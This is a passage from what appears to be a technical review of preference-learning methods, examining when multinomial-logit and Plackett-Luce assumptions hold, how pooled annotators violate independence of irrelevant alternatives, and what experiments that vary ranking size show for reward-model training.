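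Independence of irrelevant alternatives can fail in pooled data even if every individual follows the multinomial-logit model exactly. Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C the utilities 2, 0 and 1, and the other half give them 0, 2 and 1. Each option then wins half its pairwise comparisons, but in a three-way question A and B each win 37.8% of the time and C only 24.5%. A learner who uses pairs concludes that the options are equally good, while one who uses three-way questions estimates C's utility to be 0.43 lower than the others' (own calculation).

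Neither estimate describes any of the annotators, and collecting more answers will not make the two agree. This also limits what the travel surveys can show. Their pooled choices might violate IIA because travellers differ, even if no individual traveller is influenced by irrelevant options. A learner needs several answers from each person to distinguish between these explanations. The model with shared hidden features from Negahban and colleagues makes this practical, but it assumes that each person follows MNL.

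Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of utilities can reproduce that pattern. Such cycles may be uncommon in practice. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* found that in 38 of its 41 topics, one proposal beat every other in pairwise majority votes. This is only weak evidence for MNL, because many other models also imply that such a winner exists.

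The results of Alovisetti and colleagues do not require Gumbel noise, but they do require the noise to be independent across items. Items that are near-copies of each other violate this requirement. Pooling annotators also violates it, because someone who likes one short answer more than average probably likes other short answers too.

### Experiments that vary K

Lee and colleagues tested their algorithm M-AUPO on synthetic data with $d=5$, 100 possible prompts and 100 responses. They set $K$ to 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10 and averaged the results over 20 runs of 200 questions each. The suboptimality gap fell as $K$ grew. At $K=5$ the final gap was 0.04 with the full likelihood and 0.02 with rank breaking, compared with 0.07 to 0.17 for three other ways of choosing the options. Lee and colleagues attribute rank breaking's advantage to approximation errors in how the full-likelihood version selects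 its sets.

They repeated the test with 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets, TREC-DL, which has 100 candidate answers per question, and NECTAR, which has seven. A language model supplied 2,048 features for each answer, and a separate reward model generated the rankings in place of a human. Over 20,000 questions, the gap again shrank as $K$ rose from 2 to 7. Because the reward model need not be linear in the features, the experiment partly tests the assumption of linear utilities.

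Simulated Plackett-Luce answers cannot test whether people follow the Plackett-Luce model. They also take no time and get no noisier as the list grows, so such an experiment favours large $K$ by construction. The same applies to *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a website where people vote on several AI-generated images or videos at once. The paper argues, plausibly, that people can take in several pictures more quickly than several texts. But its main result, that rankings settle 16.3 times faster than with the Elo system used for chess, comes from simulated votes on 50 models. The figure also includes gains from a better choice of opponents and a different scoring method.

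Answers from another AI system come closer to a real test than answers generated by a choice formula. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna looked at images of a simulated robot arm and ranked three, four or five at a time by progress on a task. Each method used 728 queries, and the researchers trained a reward model and then a robot on the answers. The table shows the robot's average success rate over five runs.

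| Answers and method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 4, full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 5, full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 3, rank breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, rank breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, rank breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% |

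Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of five similar options contains 5.4 times as much information as a pair, yet longer rankings brought no consistent gain. The paper emphasises that at least one ranking size was competitive in each task, but this is weak evidence when the best of three sizes can be picked after seeing the results. The standard errors run from 3 to 22 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the drawer task, training on pairs already worked about as well as training on the true reward, so longer rankings had no room to improve the result.

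The closest equivalent with people is still the food experiment by Wilber and colleagues, which varied the size of the question and measured time and accuracy, but asked about similarity rather than preference. The 2025 and 2026 human studies described here each used a single format or compared two interfaces.

A direct test of IIA would need few choices by comparison. A researcher could ask 250 people to choose between A and B, and another 250 to choose among A, B and a near-copy of B. The 0.69 change in the log-odds of A against B would be about 3.5 standard errors (own calculation), enough to show whether three-way answers mislead an MNL learner about those options.
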